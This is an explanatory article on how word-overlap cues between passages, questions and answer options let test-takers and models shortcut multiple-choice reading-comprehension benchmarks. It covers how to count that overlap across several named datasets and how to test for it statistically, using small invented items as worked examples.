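# Word-overlap shortcuts in multiple-choice reading-comprehension benchmarks: finding, measuring and removing them

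## How matching words can give away the answer to a reading question

In a multiple-choice reading-comprehension test, a person or a computer program gets a text and questions about it, and picks each answer from a short list. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace the format to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which Frederick J. Kelly proposed as an efficient way to measure how well pupils understood what they read. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, later adopted the format, largely because the scoring is simple and objective. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions that researchers use to compare systems.

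An item is one question about a text, called the passage, together with its answer options. The correct option is the one the answer key scores as right. The others are distractors, which should sound plausible to someone who misunderstood the passage. A test-taker who picks at random among four options will be right 25% of the time on average. This is called the chance accuracy, and a score on a four-option test means little unless it is compared with 25%.

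Five benchmarks recur in the research on this subject, all with four options per question. For the oldest, *MCTest* (2013), Richardson, Burges and Renshaw paid online workers to write 660 short fictional stories that a seven-year-old could follow, with four questions each. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has nearly 98,000 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. OneStopQA, introduced in *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020), has 486 questions on *Guardian* news articles, with each article in its original form and in two simplified versions for learners of English. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) has far longer passages, averaging about 5,000 words and punctuation marks. They are mostly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, with some *Slate* articles and other nonfiction. *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced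 Belebele, a set of 900 questions on short passages from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, available in 122 language variants.

A small invented item shows how such a test can go wrong.

> Passage: Mara opened the bakery in 1998. The river flooded the street two years later, and she moved the shop to the old mill. Her brother kept the original ovens.
>
> Question: Why did Mara move her shop?
>
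> A. The river flooded the street (correct)
> B. Rent had become too expensive
> C. Customers complained about parking
> D. A larger company bought it

Option A repeats five consecutive words from the passage's second sentence, while B, C and D share no words with the passage. Someone who knows no English could therefore choose A just by looking for shared words.

Researchers usually count such matches in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A unigram is one word, and a bigram, such as "the river", is two. An option's overlap score is the share of its n-grams that also occur in another text, such as the passage or the question. Option A scores 100% against the passage, and the other three options score zero. One such item does little harm, but a benchmark has an overlap cue if its correct options and distractors differ in this way often enough to help a test-taker choose the right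 answer.

### Two meanings of "without reading"

The claim that a system answered "without reading the passage" can mean two different things, and people do not always say which they mean.

A system can answer a reading question without understanding the passage. It may have the passage but only match its words against the options. A program that chooses an option from word matches alone is an overlap-only solver. Or the system may see only the question and options, or just the options, and rely on general knowledge or the habits of question writers. A test in which the experimenter withholds the passage, the question or both is a partial-input test.

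Word matching is enough to answer Mara's item, but without the passage the answer is reasonably hard to guess. A flood, high rent, bad parking and a takeover could each make a baker move, and a sensible guesser might well choose the rent. It is just as easy to write an item that can be answered without the passage but not by word matching. An example is "What could people buy at Mara's bakery?" with the options bread, shoes, petrol and newspapers. The answer is obvious, but none of the four options occurs in the passage, so counting shared words doesn't help.

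QuALITY shows how far the two can come apart in a real benchmark. Pang and colleagues tried the simplest matching strategy, which is to choose the option with the largest share of its words in the article. It was right 26.6% of the time, barely above chance. They also trained language models on the questions and options alone, with no article, and the best of these reached 43.3%. The same type of model got only 12 points more, 55.4%, when it also had relevant excerpts from the article. An author who ran the overlap check and stopped there would have passed QuALITY as sound and missed the bigger leak. (The overlap check is also rather blunt on texts this long, because most common words are bound to turn up somewhere in 5,000.)

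Word matching worked much better on MCTest. Richardson and colleagues wrote a program that compares words and the distances between them, without analyzing grammar or meaning. It correctly answered about 58% of the questions in the larger of their two story collections.

General knowledge is one reason a test-taker may not need the passage. Richardson and colleagues chose fiction partly to rule this out. General knowledge doesn't include what James the Turtle, the hero of one of their stories, pulled off the shelves at the grocery store. Questions about news articles and travel guides are more likely to be answerable from general knowledge. The problem also affects human test-takers. Balepur and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ozuru and colleagues in which people's scores on multiple-choice questions rose with their prior knowledge of the passage, so the scores overstated how much they had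 understood.

### The routes to an answer

Shared words can point to the correct option in several ways, and a benchmark may be free of one but not another. When Bandarkar and colleagues built Belebele, they compared correct and wrong options on all of the features below, using sequences of one to four words.

In the simplest case, the correct option is copied from the passage, such as "The river flooded the street", and the question writer made up the other three. Richardson and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a question asks for the dog's name and only one of the four names appears in the story. That name must be right, so the test-taker can choose it without working out which character is the dog.

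Copying words from the passage gives the answer away only if the distractors don't copy them as well. In one of the sample items in Lai and colleagues, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, telling him that she doesn't have enough money to pay for it. She later explains that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. The question asks why she handed the letter back. A test-taker who matched words would wrongly choose "she had no money to pay the postage", which repeats her excuse. But if the correct option in every item of a benchmark matched the passage less than the distractors did, a test-taker could choose whichever option matched least. This reverse cue would give away the answer as much as the ordinary one does.

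An option can also share words with the question. If the correct option in Mara's item were "Her shop was under water", it would be the only one of the four options to share words ("her shop") with the question. This comparison doesn't use the passage, so the cue remains even when an experimenter removes the passage.

Now suppose the writer also draws the distractors from the passage, using "Mara opened the bakery" and "Her brother kept the original ovens". These match the passage as closely as the correct option does. But the question contains "move" and "shop", and the passage's second sentence has both (counting "moved" as a match for "move"), while each of the other sentences shares only one word with the question. A program can therefore find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and pick the only option that appears in it, "The river flooded the street".

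Lai and colleagues had crowd workers sort a sample of 500 RACE questions by the kind of reasoning each required. The easiest class was word matching, where the question exactly matches a stretch of the passage and the answer is self-evident. It made up 15.8% of RACE overall, 29.4% of the middle-school exams and 11.3% of the high-school exams. I would treat these figures as a rough guide at best.

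Even when a question requires reasoning, only one of its answer options may appear in the relevant sentence of the passage. The workers' labels do not record whether this is the case.

Words shared among the options can also give away the answer. When a writer makes distractors by altering the correct option, that option tends to share more words with the others than they share with each other. For example, suppose the options are "The river flooded the street", "The river flooded the mill", "A fire damaged the street" and "Rent had become too expensive". The first shares "the river flooded" with the second and "the street" with the third, and no other option overlaps this closely with as many others. A test-taker who has seen neither the passage nor the question might reasonably guess the first. Bandarkar and colleagues checked for this pattern because it could let a model narrow down the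 options quickly.

Sometimes the correct option is the one that differs from the others. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an item with no passage whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A language model given only the options can choose the can because it is the only drink. It can also infer that the question is probably about recycling, because the other three do not degrade, and choose the can for that reason. The paper treats the odd-one-out guess as a harmful shortcut and the inference as much less of a problem, since a model that reconstructs the question and then answers it has more or less done the task. A correct answer from the options alone is therefore a reason to check the item, but not proof that the item is bad.

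Option length is a separate cue that often accompanies these. A longer option has more words that might occur in the passage, and a writer trying to make the correct option strictly true may pad it with qualifications. The options in Mara's item are nearly equal in length, with three of five words and one of four. OneStopQA's options are also similar in length on average. Berzak and colleagues report a mean of 7.2 words for correct options, and means between 6.9 and 8.1 for their three types of distractor.

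### What the score then measures

People use reading scores as evidence of comprehension. When matching words leads to the correct option, part of the score is evidence of matching instead, and the total doesn't show how large that part is. Matching has some value, since good readers also find the sentence about the flood. But a word matcher gets Mara's item right only because the writer happened to reuse the passage's wording, so its success is a poor guide to how it would handle a paraphrase.

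People can also answer many reading questions correctly after a quick search. Pang and colleagues showed people a question and its options, then gave them 40 seconds with the article and five more seconds to answer. That was too little time to read the article properly, but enough to skim it or search for a keyword. Most of them still chose the correct option on about half of the questions in the finished benchmark. They may have guessed some of those answers from the question alone, so the result does not show how much word matching alone helped.

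Berzak and colleagues estimated how much of a model's score might not depend on the passage. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, answered 82.9% of RACE questions correctly with the full input and 47.1% when they trained and tested it without the passages. The second score is 22 points above chance, so up to 22 points of the full score could come from patterns in the questions and options. The true figure may be lower, because a model that has the passage may use it to answer questions it could also have guessed. On OneStopQA, the same model scored 86.0% with the passage and 37.2% without it, which is only 12 points above chance. Someone who saw only the two full-input scores would have taken them as roughly equal evidence of reading.

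## Counting the overlap of each option with the passage, the question and the other options

When a model scores well without the passages, as RoBERTa did on RACE, the score alone doesn't show which cue helped it. Counting shared words is the easiest way to start looking for that cue. It needs no model, and a benchmark author can do it while the questions are still being written.

### The overlap score

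For an option *o*, a comparison text *T* and a run length *n*, the overlap score is

$$\text{overlap}_n(o,T)=\frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } o \text{ that also occur in } T}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } o}$$

An option of *m* words has *m* − *n* + 1 n-grams, so a five-word option has five unigrams, four bigrams, three trigrams and two 4-grams. If the program ignores capitals and punctuation, the options in Mara's item have these scores against the passage:

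| Option | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The river flooded the street (correct) | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| B. Rent had become too expensive | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 |
| C. Customers complained about parking | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| D. A larger company bought it | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 |

*T* can also be the question or another option. All four options score zero on both of those comparisons, so the match with the passage is the only overlap cue in this item.

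An author who computes overlap for only one value of *n* can miss a copied phrase or mistake scattered words for one. The false option "The river flooded the old mill" scores 6/6 on unigrams and 5/5 on bigrams because it splices two phrases from the passage together at the word "the". Only the trigram (3/4) and 4-gram (1/3) scores show the splice. Changing one word of the correct option gives "The river flooded her street". The unigram score stays at 5/5, since "her" occurs elsewhere in the passage, but the bigram score falls to 2/4 and the 4-gram score to 0/2.

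### Which options to compare with what

An overlap cue is a difference in overlap between correct options and distractors, so finding one requires comparing the scores of the two groups. Bandarkar and colleagues list six such comparisons in an appendix on Belebele.

Their list starts with overlap between the options and the passage, which is the comparison that catches Mara's item.

The next step is to measure each option's overlap with the question. This identifies correct options like "Her shop was under water", which scores 2/5 against Mara's question, while the three original distractors score zero.

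The appendix seems to list this comparison twice. Its second and fourth entries both compare how often correct and wrong options overlap with the question, and neither has a formula. Possibly one was meant to measure how much of an option overlaps, and the other whether it overlaps at all. Both are worth computing because they can give different results. Suppose every correct option shares a tenth of its words with the question, while one distractor in ten consists entirely of question words and the others share none. The average overlap is then 10% in both groups, but every correct option has some overlap and only a tenth of the distractors do.

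To measure overlap among the options, the appendix compares pairs that include the correct option with pairs of wrong ones. A drawback of the overlap score is that it can change when the two options swap places. "The river flooded the street" scores 3/5 against "A fire damaged the street", but 2/5 in reverse, because "the" occurs twice in the first option and once in the second. Jaccard similarity is a symmetric alternative. It is the number of distinct words two options share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

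A question might have the four options "The river flooded the street", "The river flooded the mill", "A fire damaged the street" and "Rent had become too expensive", the first of which is correct. Pairs that include the correct option average 30% Jaccard similarity, and pairs of distractors average 4%. This gap overstates what a guesser would gain, because the distractor about the mill averages 24% with the other three options, nearly as much as the correct option does.

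The list also includes option length, in characters and words. Length affects every overlap score because it sets the denominator.

### Finding the relevant sentence first

The remaining comparison in the appendix checks whether a test-taker could use the question to find one sentence and then take the answer from it. Suppose the options in Mara's item are now "The river flooded the street", "Mara opened the bakery", "Her brother kept the original ovens" and "Rent had become too expensive". The first three all score 100% against the whole passage.

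The program first counts how many of the question's words occur in each sentence of the passage. With exact matching, each of the three sentences has one match ("Mara", "shop" and "her"). If the program also treats "moved" as a match for "move", the second sentence has the most matches, with two.

It then scores each option against that sentence alone. The correct option, "The river flooded the street", now scores far above the others with 5/5. "Mara opened the bakery" gets 1/4, "Her brother kept the original ovens" 1/6 and the rent option 0/5. The 1/4 and 1/6 come entirely from the word "the".

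The denominator also matters in the first step. If the program divides each sentence's matches by the length of the sentence, the long second sentence scores 2/17, which is lower than the 1/6 that each of the other two scores. Dividing by the length of the question avoids this because that length is the same for every sentence.

A sample item from Bandarkar and colleagues shows how a writer can defeat this method. The question asks what an insect's ability to fold its wings back increases, and the options are "Food supply", "Hiding spaces", "Finding mates" and "Flight speed". The question shares the most words with a sentence about insects folding their wings, but none of the options shares a word with that sentence, so a program that followed the two steps would have to guess. The correct option, "Hiding spaces", is supported by the next sentence, which mentions "small places to hide".

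Where an option matches the passage can also be a cue to the answer, even without the question. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar studied 1,225 multiple-choice questions that 73 crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, looking for signs that the workers had taken mental shortcuts. One sign was a correct option that matched a span in the first or last sentence of the passage, on the theory that people remember the beginning and end of a text best. If a benchmark's writers do this often, a test-taker could favor options from those sentences without reading the question. Belebele's features draw on this work but don't include this check.

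### Choices that change the score

Two people can apply the same formula to the same item and get different numbers, because the formula leaves several things open.

The overlap score depends on how the program counts repeated words. Suppose the option is "Her brother sold her shop" and the question is "Why did Mara move her shop?" If every word in the option counts, the score is 3/5. If each word in the question can be matched only once, it is 2/5. If the program first reduces the option to its distinct words, it is 2/4. Counting distinct words is probably the safer default for long options, where words like "the" recur and can dominate the score.

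Function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", create matches that mean little. "She closed the business" scores 2/4 against Mara's passage because of "she" and "the". Without function words it scores 0/2. But removing these words can leave a short option with nothing to count. Lists of function words also often include "not", so two options with opposite meanings can become identical. The program has to remove the words from both texts before it forms bigrams. Otherwise it will look for "flooded street" in a passage that has "flooded the street".

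A gentler method keeps every word but gives rare words more weight. A common weight is log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of items in the benchmark and *d* is the number of items that contain the word. A word that occurs in every item has zero weight. The weighted score is the total weight of the matching words divided by the total weight of all the words in the option. Suppose "mill" has a weight of 3, "shop" 1, "caught" and "fire" 2 each, and "the" 0. "The mill caught fire" then scores 3/7, or 43%, and "The shop caught fire" scores 1/5, or 20%. Without weights, both score 2/4. Weighting is useful because a test-taker who scans for a word will find an unusual one more easily.

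Stemming reduces words to their stems, so "moved" matches "move". In the insect item, exact matching against the passage scores the correct option, "Hiding spaces", 0/2 and "Finding mates" 1/2. With stemming, "hiding" matches "hide" and "finding" matches "find", so the scores rise to 1/2 and 2/2. Stemming doesn't match "flight" with "fly", or synonyms such as "spaces" and "places". Stemmed scores better reflect the overlap a person would notice, but a program that only matches exact strings can't use the extra matches.

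Some researchers replace n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Malaviya and colleagues used its length to estimate how much their workers had copied from the passage into the questions and options. It can detect copying even after light editing. Only half of the bigrams in "The river flooded her street" occur in the passage, but four of its five words occur in order in one passage sentence. However, the gaps can be very long. "Mara moved the ovens" scores 4/4, although its words come from three sentences and nobody in the story moves the ovens. Limiting the comparison to one passage sentence at a time fixes this.

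An option with fewer than *n* words has no n-grams, so the formula divides zero by zero. This is common in Belebele, where the English options average 4.2 words, with a standard deviation of 2.9. All four options in the insect item have two words and therefore no trigrams. A program can score such options as zero or leave them out. Scoring them as zero turns a difference in length into an apparent difference in overlap, because only the longer options can match. Leaving them out avoids this, but the 4-gram result then describes only the longer options, so the author should report how many remain.

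### Reporting a count that others can interpret

With so many ways to count overlap, a percentage alone is hard to interpret. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of careful reporting. To find out whether people could answer OneStopQA's questions by simple word matching, it compares them with the questions in SQuAD, a 2016 dataset in which every answer is a stretch of text copied from the passage.

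| Share of the question found in the passage | OneStopQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Unigrams | 46% | 53% |
| Unigrams, content words only | 38% | 49% |
| Bigrams | 12% | 20% |

Hadar and colleagues name the software package and its version, and they state the denominators. They also show that the comparison is fair on length, which matters because a longer passage has more chances to contain a matching word. Questions average 10 words in both datasets, and passages average 110 words in OneStopQA and 120 in SQuAD.

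The overlap figure depends heavily on the denominator. The 53% for SQuAD is the share of the question's words that occur in the passage. As a share of the passage's words, the overlap is only 7%, and the harmonic mean of the two, which some papers report instead, is 12%. Someone who compared one paper's 53% with another's 12% could wrongly conclude that the amount of overlap differed greatly.

The paper also counts matches between the question's words and the text inside and outside the critical span, the part of the passage that a reader needs for the answer. For unigrams the difference is small, 33% inside against 28% outside, and the authors conclude that the relevant text doesn't differ drastically from the rest. That seems slightly too strong, because the gap is larger for bigrams (10% against 3%) and content words (about 29% against 15%). The critical span is also much shorter than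 the rest of the passage, averaging 32 of about 109 words, which should reduce its chance of matching. The question's words are therefore a weak guide to the relevant part of the passage.

None of these figures involve the answer options, so they can't show whether OneStopQA's correct options match the passage more than its distractors do. They do bear on how easily someone could find the relevant sentence.

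### When the passage is too long

On articles as long as QuALITY's, single-word overlap can give many options the same or nearly the same score. QuALITY's options average 11.2 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Suppose, for illustration, that each word of an 11-word option has a 90% chance of occurring somewhere in the article, independently of the others. About 31% of options would then score 11/11 and another 38% would score 10/11, so roughly 70% of all options, right or wrong, would have one of these two scores.

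Pang and colleagues report that choosing the option with the highest overlap works barely better than chance on QuALITY. This supports their conclusion that correct options do not overlap more than incorrect ones, but only for single words. If correct options copied whole phrases from the article and distractors didn't, a score that bunches near 100% would still give a near-chance result, because the words in both would occur somewhere in the article.

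Their plot of the scores also needs careful reading, because it compares the correct option with the highest-scoring of the three distractors. The highest of three scores will usually be above a single score if all four options come from the same distribution, so the distractors' curve should be higher even in a benchmark with no cue.

When nearly all the words in the options occur in the passage, longer n-grams can still help, because the length of the longest shared run can separate a copied phrase from scattered words. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) gives an example from CLAPNQ, a dataset with free-form answers instead of options. There, 97.6% of the tokens in the reference answers occur in the passage, but only 4% of the answers are a single continuous stretch of it, and the longest shared run covers on average about 54% of an answer. The single-word score is high there because the answers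 reuse the passage's wording, not because the passages are especially long, but the longest shared run is useful in both cases.

Shortening the comparison text also helps. To fit QuALITY's articles into models with short inputs, Pang and colleagues ranked each article's sentences by their similarity to the question and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to 300 words. One of their similarity measures was the share of the question's words that a sentence contained. An author could score the options against the same excerpts, which would extend the sentence-finding method above to long texts.

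### Translation and word-splitting

Bandarkar and colleagues wrote and checked Belebele's questions in English, then had professionals translate them. The passages already existed in every language because they came from FLORES-200, an earlier collection of translated texts. The translators could therefore consult the translated passage, and were instructed to write names, dates and units as they appeared there. If the Hungarian passage had "Jesus", the question had to use it too, even if the translator preferred "Jézus".

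Ordinary words can still drift apart. The insect item is available in Portuguese, and counting exact single words against the passage gives different results in the two languages:

| English option | Score | Portuguese option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food supply | 1/2 | Suprimento de comida | 1/3 |
| Hiding spaces (correct) | 0/2 | Esconderijos | 0/1 |
| Finding mates | 1/2 | Encontrar parceiros/as | 2/3 |
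| Flight speed | 0/2 | Velocidade de voo | 1/3 |

In English, the correct option ties for the lowest score. In Portuguese, it alone has the lowest score, so choosing the option with the least overlap would work. "Food" no longer matches, because the Portuguese passage has "alimento" and the option has "comida". Two distractors match only on "de" ("of"), so if the program drops function words, they score zero and the tie returns. The 2/3 score also depends on splitting "parceiros/as" at the slash. This is only one item, but its ranking changes with small differences in translation and in how the program counts words.

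Broader evidence suggests that translation lowers overlap. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to answer "yes" when the two sentences share many words. Translators had worked on the two sentences in each test pair separately. The correct answer was "yes" for a third of the pairs. One model trained on English answered "yes" for 32.4% of the English pairs and 27.0% of the translated ones. The researchers attribute the drop to reduced overlap, which they inferred from the models' behavior without counting words. The effect was weaker on reading questions whose translators had seen the question and passage together, which is closer to how Belebele's translators worked.

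*TyDi QA* (2020) counts how many words a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer, ignoring the 100 most frequent words. In XQuAD, a set of SQuAD questions and passages that professionals translated into other languages, the average is 1.52 words in English, 1.29 in Arabic and 1.13 in Russian. Inflection probably explains some of the difference, since a word that changes its ending with its role in the sentence will often fail an exact match. The figures are also not perfectly comparable, because 200 characters hold different amounts of text in different languages.

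A drop in overlap doesn't create a cue if it is equal for correct options and distractors. But translation will affect the two groups differently if a benchmark's correct options are mostly copied and its distractors mostly paraphrased, or the other way round.

Scripts without spaces between words cause a more basic failure. Belebele covers 29 scripts and includes Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. A program that splits text at spaces will treat a whole Chinese clause as one word, so nearly every option will score zero and the benchmark will look balanced even if it isn't. *TyDi QA* left Thai and Japanese out of its simplified task because the lack of spaces broke some existing tools. Counting runs of characters avoids the problem, but single characters recur so often that nearly every option can score high, as happens with single words in long English texts. Word-splitting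 software can be used instead, but it may divide the same phrase differently in the passage and in the option.

There seems to be no published count of option–passage overlap in Belebele's non-English versions. In the nearest work, a 2026 audit titled *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li looked for traces of English that might help models on translated Chinese benchmarks. They translated 100 Chinese Belebele items back into English and compared three models' scores on these and the English originals. The models scored between 0 and 2.3 points lower on the back-translated items, too little to distinguish from no effect with fewer than 90 usable items per model. All three also scored above 95% on the originals, which left little room for any cue to help. Bandarkar and colleagues' statistical test therefore confirmed the balance only for the English questions. Relying on it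 in Thai or Finnish would require repeating the count with a word-splitter and stemmer suited to that language.

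## Testing whether correct options differ from distractors across the whole benchmark

In almost any benchmark, some correct options match the passage more than their distractors do and others match it less. A statistical test can show whether these differences lean one way more than chance would explain, but it has to account for the options coming in groups of four.

### The paired t-test

Let *c* be the overlap score of the correct option in item *i*, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ be the scores of its distractors. The item's difference is

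$$d_i=c_i-\frac{w_{i1}+w_{i2}+w_{i3}}{3}$$

For *N* items whose differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the sample mean typically falls from the true mean by chance. Statistical software uses *t* and *N* − 1 degrees of freedom to compute the p-value, which is the probability of a *t* at least this far from zero if the true mean difference were zero.

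The eight items below are invented. Every option has five words, so its unigram score against the passage is a multiple of 20%. Item 1 is Mara's question with three new distractors: "Her brother sold the bakery", "The original shop was small" and "The mill had lower rent".

| Item | Correct option | Distractors | Distractor mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80, 60, 40 | 60 | +40 |
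| 2 | 80 | 80, 60, 40 | 60 | +20 |
| 3 | 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +20 |
| 4 | 60 | 60, 40, 20 | 40 | +20 |
| 5 | 20 | 60, 40, 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 6 | 100 | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | +20 |
| 7 | 40 | 40, 20, 0 | 20 | +20 |
| 8 | 60 | 40, 20, 0 | 20 | +40 |

The differences have a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 18.5. The standard error is 18.5/√8, or 6.5 points, so *t* is about 3.1 and the p-value about 0.02. Eight items are too few to judge a real benchmark, but the calculation is the same for 900.

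Subtracting within each item removes differences between items that have nothing to do with whether correct options stand out. For example, all four options in item 6 take most of their words from the passage, while those in item 3 take almost none. An ordinary two-sample t-test comparing the eight correct options with the 24 distractors counts these differences as noise. The gap is still 20 points, but the p-value rises to 0.11 and the cue seems to disappear.

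Pooling can also err in the other direction, because it treats every distractor as a separate piece of evidence. In Mara's original item, all three distractors score zero because the writer chose to invent them instead of copying from the passage, and the pooled test would count that one choice three times.

Items that share a passage raise a milder form of the same problem. Belebele's 900 questions use only 488 passages. QuALITY has 6,737 questions on 381 articles, and each writer wrote ten questions per article before the researchers filtered them, so one writer's habit could affect up to ten items. A simple precaution is to average the differences for each passage and run the t-test on those averages.

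### The win rate and the permutation test

A mean difference doesn't show how many questions a test-taker could get right using overlap alone. Suppose the correct option has 5 points more overlap than every distractor in nine items out of ten, and 45 points less than every distractor in the tenth. The mean difference is zero, yet choosing the option with the most overlap gives the right answer 90% of the time.

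The win rate measures this directly. If *h* options in item *i* tie for the highest score, the item contributes 1/*h* when the correct option is one of them and zero when it isn't:

$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{correct option has the highest score in item } i]}{h_i}$$

In the invented set, the correct option wins in items 1, 3, 6 and 8 and ties with one distractor in items 2, 4 and 7. With each tie counted as half a win, the win rate is 5.5/8, or 69%.

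For *N* four-option items, the standard error of the win rate at chance is √(0.25 × 0.75/*N*), which is 1.44 percentage points for 900 items. About 95% of benchmarks of that size with no cue would have a win rate within 1.96 standard errors of 25%, so a result between about 22% and 28% can't be distinguished from chance. The formula assumes no ties. Splitting ties makes the win rate vary less, so the true range is somewhat narrower.

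A permutation test avoids such approximations. If there is no cue, the label "correct" could equally belong to any of the four options. The program picks one option at random in each item, treats it as the correct one, recalculates the statistic and repeats the process many times. It must reshuffle labels only within items, for the same reason that the t-test must be paired.

There are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign the labels in eight items, few enough to try them all. The mean difference is at least 20 points, in either direction, in 1,065 of them, so the p-value is 0.016, close to the t-test's. For a full benchmark, 10,000 random relabelings are usually enough. If *b* out of *B* random relabelings give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). The same relabelings can also test the win rate.

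It's worth reporting both statistics, as Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, did for a different cue. They wanted to know whether correct options concern more widely discussed things than distractors do. For each question they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the options taken together, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. With four options, the correct one should receive 25% of the passages on average if there is no cue. (The shares add up to 100%, so comparing the correct option's share with 25% amounts to comparing it with the distractors' mean.)

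On 489 immunopharmacology exam questions, the correct option's average share was significantly above 25%, but it was the most prevalent option in only 27.4% of questions, 1.2 standard errors above chance. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the correct option was the most prevalent in 34.0% of questions with the original distractors and 19.4% with distractors written by the language model GPT-OSS-120B. The second rate is below chance, which looks like a reverse cue.

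Ties could explain both oddities. Zotos and colleagues describe their figure as the share of items in which the correct answer has *higher* prevalence than the distractors, which suggests they counted ties as losses. If five passages fell among four options at random, two options would tie for the top 35% of the time, and the correct one would win outright only 16% of the time. Real passages on one topic tend to cluster, so the true baseline is probably between 16% and 25%. A result of 27.4% could therefore indicate a clear cue, and 19.4% might not indicate a reverse cue.

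### The best of three distractors

The plot of QuALITY's scores compares the correct option with the highest-scoring distractor, which makes the distractors look stronger than they are. If there is no cue and every option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, the correct option averages 50% and the highest-scoring of three distractors averages 75%. That distractor outscores the correct option in three items out of four. In the invented set, where the correct options have an advantage, this comparison reduces their average lead from 20 points to 5.

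It can also make a strong cue look weak. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, studied VCR, a benchmark of four-option questions about images. For each option, they counted the runs of one to three words it shared with the question and, separately, those it shared with a list of objects in the image.

| Text compared with the options | Correct option has more matches than every distractor | Best distractor has more matches than the correct option |
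|---|---|---|
| Question | 66.29% | 29.16% |
| Objects in the image | 42.75% | 40.23% |

The correct option has an advantage in the second row, even though the figures look almost balanced. It is one of four options, so without a cue it would win at most 25% of the time. The remaining 17% of items are ties. If each tie counts as a half, a third or a quarter of a win, depending on how many options share the top score, the win rate for objects in the image is between 47% and 51%, roughly double the chance rate. Wang and colleagues counted matches without dividing by the option's length, so part of the advantage may come from correct options being longer.

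### What Belebele's p-value supports

Bandarkar and colleagues used t-tests to check whether Belebele's correct and wrong options had the same distribution of features. They report a p-value of 0.81 for the finished collection. MCTest "largely fails" the test, with a p-value below 0.01.

Belebele's p-value of 0.81 means that, if there were no true difference between correct options and distractors, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise 81% of the time. The result is consistent with no true difference, but also with any difference too small for the test to detect. It therefore does not prove that Belebele has no overlap cue, or show an 81% probability that it has none.

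How small the observed gap is depends on the standard error, which the researchers don't report. Suppose they paired the options and the 900 differences had a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error would be 1 point, and a p-value of 0.81 would mean an observed gap of about a quarter of a point. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, would run from −1.7 to 2.2 points, which would be good evidence against a large cue. With the standard error from the eight invented items, the same p-value would give an interval from −14 to 17 points, which wouldn't rule out a large cue.

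They also give a single p-value, 0.81, for features that require 22 tests (five overlap comparisons at each of four n-gram lengths, plus length in characters and in words). Even in a benchmark with no cues, some of the 22 p-values would almost certainly fall below 0.81, so it is unlikely to be the lowest. It could come from one feature, an average or a combined test. The researchers don't say whether they paired the options, or how. Pooling them could have raised the p-value, as it did in the invented example.

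Before running the final test, the researchers used these features to discard about 20% of the questions from the last round of writing, so some of the balance comes from this filtering. This is a limited problem because test-takers only see the remaining questions. But the result is a poor guide to cues that the filter didn't look for.

The contrast with MCTest is also hard to interpret from p-values alone. MCTest has 2,640 questions, and if the researchers tested all of them, an equally large difference would give a *t* about 1.7 times as large as in Belebele. The researchers also report the accuracy of a solver trained on word counts, which is a better comparison. Belebele's t-test makes a large average difference in its English questions less likely, but it can't rule out a small one or a cue in a particular feature.

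Some researchers plan for a high p-value. In *BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021), the researchers asked 54 people to answer reading questions without the texts, and chose a t-test "with the aim of not being able to reject" the null hypothesis. This aim is a problem because a smaller study is more likely to achieve it.

### Showing that a difference is small

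The simplest and most useful remedy is to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval. The mean difference in percentage points and the win rate's distance from 25% are both easy to interpret. Many researchers also report Cohen's *d*, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. In the invented set it is 20/18.5, or 1.1. Cohen's *d* helps compare features measured on different scales, such as overlap and length, but it doesn't show how many extra questions a guesser would get right.

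In a large benchmark, even a small difference can be statistically significant. On QuALITY, choosing the option with the highest overlap was right 26.6% of the time, 1.6 points above chance. If Pang and colleagues calculated this on all 6,737 questions, the difference is three standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.002. If they used only the 2,128 test questions, the p-value is about 0.09. Either way, the gain is too small to affect most uses of the benchmark.

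An author who wants to claim that a benchmark has no meaningful cue needs an equivalence test. The author first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the benchmark passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With this test, a small sample makes it harder for the benchmark to pass, as it should.

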